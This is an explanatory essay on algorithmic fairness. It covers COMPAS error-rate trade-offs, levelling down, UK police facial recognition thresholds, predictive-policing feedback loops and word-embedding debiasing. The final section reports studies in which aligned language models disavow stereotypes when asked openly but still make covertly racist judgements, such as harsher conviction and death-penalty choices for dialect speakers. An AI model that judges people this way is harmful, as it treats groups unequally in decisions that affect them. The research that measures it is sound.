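People who agree on the target can still disagree about which error rates should be equal across groups. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and called the tool biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk score.

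Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sides' figures and showed that they were connected by a formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. If two groups have different values of p but the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs must differ.

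The formula is a way of counting people. For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 25 percent, and a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 175 |
| Everyone flagged, if 70% of them reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 75 |
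| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in the first group are three times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. Retraining can't remove this difference without changing one of the other two measures, since the counts don't depend on how the tool works.

In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If positive predictive value and the false negative rate were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

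Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three conditions for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 30 percent should reoffend. The second is that reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders should also have the same average score in both groups.

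The core of the argument is short. If a group's scores are calibrated, their average equals the base rate p. Call the average score x for reoffenders and y for non-reoffenders. Then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

(1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means every reoffender scores 100 percent and everyone else scores zero. All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Chouldechova's yes-or-no version is slightly less strict, since a tool that never flagged a non-reoffender would satisfy it even if it missed some reoffenders. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to human judges.

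### Approximate equality, and choosing by harm

Few people would object to a difference of one or two percentage points, so one reply is to require only near equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of PPV and error rates that satisfy the formula when each may differ between groups by up to five points. They found many, as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

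The formula shows that allowing small differences in PPV and FNR between groups can narrow the gap in their false positive rates. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, a PPV of 67.5 percent and an FNR of 37.5 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would be 31 and 19 percent. If the first group instead has a PPV of 70 percent and an FNR of 40 percent, and the second has 65 and 35 percent, the false positive rates become 27 and 22 percent. None of these three measures then differs by more than five points between the groups.

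Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate versions of their conditions conflict too, unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The two results are compatible because the theorem doesn't include a threshold for "nearly". Bell and colleagues supply numbers, but in their test on real data, they used the known outcomes to look for a list of people that met all three criteria. Finding a list this way shows only that a fair selection exists, which is easier than training a model to make one in advance. For some data, there was no such list. In one set of Ukrainian exam results, the base rates for boys and girls were only 6.4 points apart, but both were low, and no selection of any size met the criteria.

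Another reply is to accept the conflict and decide which error does the most harm. If a high score leads to a harsher penalty, false positives matter a great deal. Chouldechova considers a simple rule in which high-risk defendants get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then

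(longest − shortest) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a tool has false positive rates of 30 percent for one group and 10 percent for another, and a high score means twelve months in prison while a low score means none, people in the first group who would not go on to commit a crime would serve an average of 2.4 months more than such people in the second. If a high score leads to help instead, such as tutoring for struggling pupils, the harm falls on people who need help but get low scores, so Bell and colleagues recommend comparing false negative rates.

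For penalties, Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be best to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each group. "High risk" would then mean a greater chance of reoffending in one group than in the other. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat defendants with the same label differently by race, which calibration is meant to prevent. Choosing a definition of fairness by harm also requires deciding whose harm counts most. *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk, 2024) lists the question of who defines bias among the main practical limits on technical fixes in health care.

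### Missing outcomes and the choice of groups

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on arrest records, which don't capture everyone who reoffended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 40 percent in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40 and 20 percent. An analyst would conclude that the criteria conflict, although the true base rates are equal. The false positive rates would also be wrong, because the records count reoffenders who weren't arrested as people who did not reoffend.

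The hospital researchers could check costs against diagnoses and blood tests. No comparable record exists for crime, so a developer cannot simply switch to a better target. Biased arrest records can also influence where police patrol next, and so affect later records.

Fairness measures also depend on how the analyst groups people. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the women. These figures made the university look biased against women, but in four of the six largest departments, women had the higher admission rate. Their overall rate was lower because a larger share of women than men had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

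Equal averages can also hide discrimination within a group. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of applicants from four groups: lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women. It interviews every lighter-skinned woman and every darker-skinned man, and nobody else. Half the men and half the women get interviews, as do half the applicants of each skin tone, so comparing interview rates by sex alone or skin tone alone would show no disparity.

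Checking every combination would expose the problem, but the groups become small and the error rates unreliable. Some people also don't fit the available categories, or would rather not disclose their ethnicity or sexuality to the organisation that is judging them. Bell and colleagues show that splitting groups further can widen the largest difference in base rates but cannot narrow it, so there are generally fewer ways to satisfy several criteria at once.

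### Equality by making someone worse off

A developer who has settled on a target, a criterion and a set of groups can still reach equality in a way that helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and illustrate it with a system that screens for lung cancer. Suppose the system catches 80 percent of future cancers in white patients and 60 percent in Black patients. The developer raises the figure for Black patients to 70 percent by flagging more borderline cases, but going further would cause too many false alarms. The developer could close the remaining gap by making the system miss 100 more cases for every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, but this would not help any Black patient.

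Standard methods tend to produce this result, though no developer would set out to do so. A rule that two groups must have equal rates doesn't specify how high the rates should be, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the prediction was uncertain. Both groups have uncertain cases, so the way to equalize the rates with the smallest loss of accuracy is to move some up in one group and some down in the other. Bringing the worse-served group all the way up would mean overruling predictions that are less uncertain.

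Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360. In the examples they report, including one that used reweighting on German credit data, the disadvantaged group gained while the advantaged group lost. These results alone don't show that the loss was avoidable. They also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group, a result that is harder to defend. Developers often report only the gap between groups, and a smaller gap looks like progress in both cases, as it would have in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations.

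Mittelstadt and colleagues would still use equality measures to detect problems, but they propose choosing the final model by a minimum rate that it must reach for every group. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers enforce such a minimum with a single command. In one example using skin photographs, the software maximises accuracy while requiring the model to detect at least 70 percent of cases in every group.

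Supporters of equality measures reasonably answer that equality can be combined with a minimum standard. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that requiring both equality and a minimum for each group makes levelling down impossible. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that a minimum doesn't avoid the earlier disagreement about criteria, since someone still has to decide which rate must reach it.

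Some losses are also unavoidable. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down from losses that occur because the supply of places is fixed, as in a care-management programme. When the target changed from cost to illness, some white patients lost their places to sicker people. In the cancer example, white patients lose out without anyone else benefiting.

Levelling down can happen without anyone planning it, as Meta's advertising shows. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to even out which groups see certain advertisements, such as those for jobs and housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences it targeted. It also made the advertisements more expensive to run, so fewer people saw them. The settlement's targets did not require Meta to maintain the total number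 of views.

A minimum rate would have prevented that, but it offers no protection against a biased target such as health care cost.

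## Unfairness in how a system is used

Minimum rates and equal error rates are both standards for a model's predictions. They don't determine whose faces or records an organisation runs through the model, what happens to people after a mistake, or whether anyone should make the prediction. British police searches of custody photographs show how much this matters. The police knew about an error gap and had a setting that reduced it, but stopped using that setting.

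### Searching 19 million custody photographs

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The software lists the most similar faces. A trained operator compares these with the picture by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

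The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software, which comes from the company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In about 3,913 of the searches, the volunteer's photograph was not in the collection, so any face the software returned was a false positive. The table shows how often false positives occurred at different similarity thresholds.

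| Threshold | Right person found, if present | False positives: white men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
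| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, almost one in ten searches for Black women returned a wrong face, compared with one in a thousand for white women. The ratio of nearly 100 is imprecise because the figure for white women probably comes from a single wrong result. But the difference of almost ten percentage points is much too large to be due to chance, even though only 60 of the volunteers were Black women.

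A false positive here harms somebody whose old custody photograph puts them on a list of possible suspects. They are usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the picture, who isn't in the database and isn't harmed by the error.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, when they received earlier results from the laboratory. Wilding and Boffey describe the response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the police reversed the decision the following month.

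The story appeared in December 2025. The Home Office had left the episode out of its own summary, but did not dispute it when replying to the reporters. It refused to say which threshold police now use, but its published figures state that at the police's setting, the algorithm finds a person who is in the database in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm did this only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was about 10 percent or more. This strongly suggests that police use a threshold in that range.

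The forces probably had some grounds for complaint. If half the people they search for are in the database, searches using the laboratory's photographs, which were mostly sharp and well posed, would return somebody 56 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.75 and 46 percent at 0.9. The real fall, to 14 percent, was much steeper, perhaps because blurred pictures get lower scores even for the right person. But the council's figures don't separate correct matches from incorrect ones, and some of the missing leads would have pointed to the wrong people.

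The Home Office relies on operators and investigators to catch such mistakes, but the laboratory did not test how well they do it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey. The number of people police questioned after a false match is unknown.

A better algorithm might have spared the police this choice. Theirs dated from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that Cognitec had updated it several times since. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement that police could use "at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old algorithm also had a setting at which it returned no wrong faces in the test, so the new one will protect people only if the police use it at a fair setting.

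On 4 November 2026 the government responded with plans for new legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. It describes a new algorithm for retrospective searches as "highly accurate and without bias" and says forces can introduce it from 2027. A year earlier, the Home Office had expected a replacement to be in use during 2026.

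William Webster, the government's independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but found important details missing. He asks in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, how anyone will measure whether it is necessary and proportionate, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

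### Equal error rates, unequal searches

Even if the new algorithm had exactly the same false positive rate for every group, police would still choose whose pictures to search for. The laboratory used arrest figures to approximate those choices. Black people accounted for 9.6 percent of the arrests it counted but only 4.0 percent of the population of England and Wales. White people accounted for 82.5 percent of the arrests and 81.7 percent of the population.

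With a false positive rate of 1 percent for everyone, 100,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would produce 1,000 false positives. About 96 would come from searches for Black people and 825 from searches for white people. Relative to their shares of the population, Black people would have 2.4 times as many false positives as white people.

The laboratory's estimates for the existing algorithm also show the effect of whom police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, Black men would make up 5 percent of the wrong faces at the top of the list if the people searched for resembled the general population, and 16 percent if they resembled the people police arrest. An audit of the software alone would miss this difference because the algorithm and threshold are the same in both cases.

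A defender of the searches could argue that police look for suspects rather than a cross-section of the public, and that arrests may reflect who commits crimes. That could justify more searches for Black suspects, but it does much less to justify the extra risk to other Black people, whose only connection to the crime is that they resemble a suspect. Arrests also depend partly on where police look, and police take custody photographs before any court has decided whether the person did anything wrong.

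### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers add the crimes they find to those records, which the software then uses to plan the next patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with one officer and two neighbourhoods. Each day the software sends the officer to one neighbourhood, chosen at random with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. If the officer sees a crime there, the software adds it to that neighbourhood's total. The other neighbourhood gets no new records that day, even if crimes occur there.

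For example, suppose the officer would see a crime on one visit in ten in either place, but past patrols have left 60 records for North and 40 for South. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer finds 60 crimes in about 600 days in North and 40 in about 400 days in South. The totals are now 120 and 80, so North still has 60 percent of the records, and the program has twice as much apparent evidence for a difference that doesn't exist.

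If one neighbourhood really has slightly more crime, the program exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues proved that if the officer sees a crime on 10 percent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 percent of visits to the other, the program will eventually send every patrol to the second. A split in proportion to crime would send 48 percent of patrols to the first neighbourhood and 52 percent to the second.

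The loop can take a very long time to have this effect. In the example above, raising North's rate to 11 percent would increase its share of the records only from 60 to about 61 percent in 1,000 days. The loop runs faster when the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and giving each record a 1 percent chance of expiring each day. Within 1,000 days, practically all patrols were going to the neighbourhood with more drug use, although its share in proportion to drug use was 56.7 percent.

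Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the Oakland example, the busier neighbourhood's long-run share under the paper's formula is about 60 percent, fairly close to 56.7 percent. This assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods are equally willing to call the police.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction in which the program discards some of the crimes that officers discover, with a probability equal to the neighbourhood's share of patrols. In the example with equal crime, it would discard 60 percent of the 60 new crimes in North and 40 percent of the 40 in South, leaving 24 from each. The totals then move towards an even split. This is a form of reweighting, because giving each record a weight inversely proportional to the patrol share would have the same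 effect. It works because the developer knows exactly how the patrols skewed the data. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right split.

So changing the data can sometimes fix a problem that comes from how people use a system. But this correction accounts only for how often officers visit an area, not for what they do there. If they stop and search more people in North and therefore discover twice the share of crimes that they do elsewhere, the corrected program will send two-thirds of patrols to North even if crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work when records fail to track true crime rates. They also assume that each area should get police in proportion to its crime. A neighbourhood with a lot of drug use might gain more from a clinic, but correcting the patrol records would not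 show that.

The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes a similar loop in hiring, where tools learn from past hires and then help to produce the next set of biased training data. The custody database could also create a loop, since each arrest can add a photograph that later searches can return.

### What disappears when fairness is a property of the model

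In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst and colleagues (2019) question fairness research's use of abstraction, the programmer's habit of specifying a component's inputs and outputs while ignoring everything around it. Abstraction makes large software projects manageable, but whether a decision is fair often depends on what surrounds the component. Selbst and colleagues therefore argue that a correction designed this way can be ineffective, inaccurate or even dangerous.

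"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five traps. The most basic is the framing trap, which means leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. The laboratory's facial recognition test explicitly excluded the operators, although they decide whether a false positive is dismissed or leads to a visit to someone's home. A developer can also fall into the portability trap by assuming that a tool will work as well in a new setting. For instance, a threshold that suits sharp photographs may be wrong for security camera images.

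The ripple effect trap means overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. Police forces had got used to searches that returned somebody more than half the time. At the higher threshold, searches usually returned nobody, and the forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful. Better training data would not have changed what they expected from a search.

The formalism trap is reducing fairness to a formula, and the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technical. People may care about procedure as well as error rates. For example, they may care whether someone can learn that they were on a list of suspects and challenge it, which a false positive rate doesn't measure.

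This warning is hard to put into practice, since no test can include everything. A narrow test also has advantages. If the laboratory had measured the algorithm and the operators together, careful operators might have hidden the algorithm's bias, and the police would not have known what to fix. Selbst and colleagues don't reject technical work, but they want designers to pay more attention to process and to treat the people involved as part of the system. For custody searches, that could mean recording who appeared on each list, whom police questioned and what happened as a result. MCTD's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from a research centre at Cambridge, offers outsiders a way to assess whether police use of face recognition is ethical and legal.

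### When better recognition is the harm

Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, that police face recognition is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". Perfect accuracy would end false matches, but it would also let police identify almost anyone they had a picture of. If police already watch Black people more closely than others, software that recognises Black faces better makes that surveillance more effective.

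According to the laboratory's figures, at a threshold of 0.9, the old algorithm found 83.0 percent of the Black men who were in the database and 90.5 percent of the white men. Closing that gap by improving recognition of Black men would identify 75 more of them in every 1,000 such searches. This would benefit victims if the men were wanted for robbery, but it would harm the men themselves if police were trying to find out who attended a lawful protest. Webster, who supports regulated use, says that these technologies conflict directly with rights such as privacy and peaceful assembly. Retraining can't resolve that conflict, because successful identification causes it.

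Mullainathan's argument that algorithms are easier to fix than people is a partial reply. The laboratory could measure the bias precisely enough to act on, and the police greatly reduced it by changing one numerical setting, which nobody could do with a prejudiced detective. But the police changed the setting back just as easily. His argument fits uses where someone outside the organisation can see the measurements and enforce the setting, as he recognised when he called for regulation. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias 14 months after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

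Another reply is that refusing a tool leaves human bias in place. This is persuasive for hiring, where an employer has to choose somebody and the experiment with invented résumés showed how badly employers can choose unaided. It is less persuasive for custody searches. A detective without the software may still rely on a mistaken witness but won't look through 19 million faces, so someone arrested once, years ago and at the other end of the country, would have little reason to fear becoming a suspect through a chance resemblance. The reply is weaker still for scanning crowds, because no police force has enough officers to recognise thousands of passers-by from memory.

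The case for improving the technology is strongest when the person it is meant to recognise wants it to work. A traveller whom a passport gate keeps rejecting, or a doctor whose dictation software can't transcribe her accent, gains directly from a better-trained model. Birhane's question about whether the tool is necessary still applies, but the people it serves badly can help answer it.

Police searches can also benefit people who never asked for them. The Home Office says they help identify missing and dead people. It also reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. It says crime in Croydon fell 10.5 percent compared with the previous year, but this is weaker evidence because crime could have fallen for other reasons.

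Police have a good case for searching custody photographs when investigating a murder or looking for a missing child, provided that the algorithm has similar error rates across groups and an outside body controls the match threshold. The case is much weaker for a minor theft, where the search exposes strangers to suspicion for little gain. The argument for refusing to use the system is strongest for scanning a peaceful demonstration, because greater accuracy makes the harm worse. The case for predictive patrols depends more on the records used to direct them. A program that uses burglaries reported by residents avoids much of the feedback loop, while one that relies on drug arrests has no independent record for checking whether it is finding crime or repeating past patrols.

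## Language models: whether alignment training removes stereotypes or hides them

Language models learn stereotypes from ordinary text, much as systems trained on arrest records reproduce the habits of past policing. A model trained on news articles and web pages learns to link "nurse" with "she" in the same way it learns to link "Paris" with "France". Developers have been trying to remove the unwanted links for about ten years. Their main tool today is *alignment training*, the later stage of training in which a language model learns from human or written guidance how to answer. Chatbots trained this way rarely endorse a stereotype when asked about it directly, but researchers disagree about whether the training has removed the stereotype or only made it harder to find.

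### Taking gender out of word vectors

The argument goes back to word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Training places the vectors of two words close together if the words tend to appear in similar contexts. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular embedding of Google News articles, in which each vector has 300 numbers. The step from one vector to another can represent a relationship between the words. The step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen" and the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

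The embedding places "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man", even though the phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". Writers presumably mention a nurse's sex mostly when it is unusual, so simple word counts would not reveal the association. The embedding reflects it because it draws on all the contexts that words share, not only on how often they appear side by side.

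Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the differences within pairs such as "she" and "he" point in roughly the same direction, which they call the gender direction, g. For every word that isn't about gender by definition, their method removes the part of its vector w that lies along g:

new w = w − (w · g) × g

It then rescales the vector to length 1. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that neutral words like "babysit" are equally close to both. Words such as "queen" keep their gender.

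To test the correction, the researchers generated 150 analogies based on "she" and "he" and asked ten online workers to judge each one. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19 percent of the analogies before the correction and 6 percent after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the corrected one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

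Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that the method mostly hid the bias. A made-up example with three numbers per word shows why. The first number stands for gender, and the correction sets it to zero.

| Word | Original vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

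The similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" falls only from 0.87 to 0.80, while the similarity between "nurse" and "engineer" rises from −0.36 to 0. None of the three words leans towards "he" or "she" any more, but the two that used to lean towards "she" are still close together.

Gonen and Goldberg checked whether this happens in real embeddings. They used a program to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters by similarity alone, and trained a classifier on some words to predict which gender others were originally associated with. Random guessing would be right half the time. They also tested vectors that Jieyu Zhao and others had trained from scratch with a changed objective, which pushes gender into a single number that users can then discard.

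| Correction | Clusters match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the gender direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Training from scratch | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Retraining did not solve the problem either, because its objective used the same narrow definition of bias. If past managers favoured men, a program that reads résumés could learn to prefer words that used to be closer to "he" than to "she", even though none of them still is.

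Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed this kind of indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. Their correction moved "receptionist" down the list of words associated with softball, but they had no reliable way to measure such effects across the whole vocabulary. Not everything that Gonen and Goldberg recovered is a stereotype. "Nurse" and "caregiver" are close partly because both jobs involve looking after people, and a method that separated them would make the embedding represent their meanings less accurately.

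### Asking openly and asking indirectly

Chatbots use much larger networks, in which the vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, keeps whatever associations help with prediction. In alignment training, people typically compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

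*Explicit tests* ask a model openly about a group. One benchmark describes a Black and a white person who are both unemployed and asks who didn't work hard enough to keep their job, without giving any information that could settle it. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly replied that it couldn't tell on 98 percent of such questions.

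*Implicit tests* look for associations without asking about them. The best-known one for people, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly someone sorts words when, say, "flower" and "pleasant" share a key. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so Bai and colleagues gave them a list of words and told them to write one of two group words after each. In one run GPT-4 had to put "boy" or "girl" after 14 school subjects. It gave "girl" to five of the seven humanities and "boy" to five of the seven sciences, which produces a score of

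5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, 1 means every word followed the stereotype, and −1 means every word went against it. Choosing between "white" and "black", GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 such prompts on eight models and found an association for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to have higher scores. The models refused a fifth of the related decision tasks but never refused the word test, so the word test did not trigger whatever alignment training had taught them about sensitive questions. Because all eight models had already been through alignment training, researchers have to compare models with and without it to find out what it changes.

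### Judging speakers by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) made one such comparison in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using a test that never mentions race. They showed 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Speech recognisers often get this dialect's words wrong, but these models were given the correct words, so the test measured how they judged the writer.

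The three older models linked the dialect most strongly with adjectives including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also chosen for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, they chose to convict in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These rates pool old and new models, and no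 court decides cases this way, so they are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in practice. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the bias wasn't just a reaction to unusual writing.

To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, the first of the two to be trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models openly linked with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for adjectives linked with the dialect rose from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not statistically significant. The comparison used nine prompts in each condition, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

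Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback "obscures" the racism, but their own explanation suggests a gap in the training data. They say the common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally, so training corrected the judgements it covered and left the others unchanged. If they are right, adding such examples might help, but the study did not test this.

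Some evidence also suggests that tuning can reduce a bias the prompt doesn't ask about. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced completions that praised the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the tuned models did.

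### When a model reads "black" as a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that alignment can make an implicit bias worse. The study compared Meta's Llama 3 before and after alignment training, using 9,232 prompts with matched wording for the explicit and implicit versions. An explicit prompt might ask how far the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", while the implicit version asks it to pair up the words.

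| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with an explicit stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was no longer treating "black" and "white" as races. To check, they used a smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, and saved its *activations* (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each word) for "black" and "white" in the word-pairing prompts. They then prompted the model to answer whether a hidden word referred to race or colour, and inserted the saved activations in place of the hidden word. If this made "colour" a more likely answer, the model had been processing the word as a colour.

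Sun and colleagues subtracted the rise in the probability of "race" from the rise in the probability of "colour". The result was 0.188 for the aligned model, almost the same as with a prompt that explicitly identified the words as colours (0.189). For the base model it was −0.022, so that model gave the two meanings about equal weight. They conclude that alignment training teaches a model to be careful about race only when it detects that race is involved, which the aligned model fails to do when the prompt is ambiguous.

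To test this, the researchers saved the small model's activations for the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them during the word-pairing task, so that the model would represent the two colour words as races. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, and pairings of "black" with weapons fell from 90 to 57.5 percent. Inserting the activations worked best in the network's early layers and had little effect after the eighteenth of 32, which suggests that the model determines a word's meaning early.

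Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers wrote 431 examples in which a question used "black" and "white" loosely and the answer treated them as races. Training on these brought biased pairings down to 42.4 percent, slightly past the neutral 50. But when the researchers fine-tuned every layer, the model failed to answer 16.8 percent of other bias questions, up from 0.7 percent. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers reduced bias by the same amount, and the model failed to answer 3.7 percent.

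But many of the example answers described discrimination, such as unequal enforcement of workplace rules. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned to associate these words with unfairness as well as race. Inserting activations avoids that problem, and its effect was about half as large.

The choice of the smaller model also weakens the explanation. After alignment, it still agreed with 61.1 percent of the explicit stereotypes, even though those prompts made race much easier to notice. A safeguard that failed so often on these prompts can't account for much of the difference between open and indirect questions. The explanation fits the larger model's behaviour better, but the researchers did not examine that model's internal workings.

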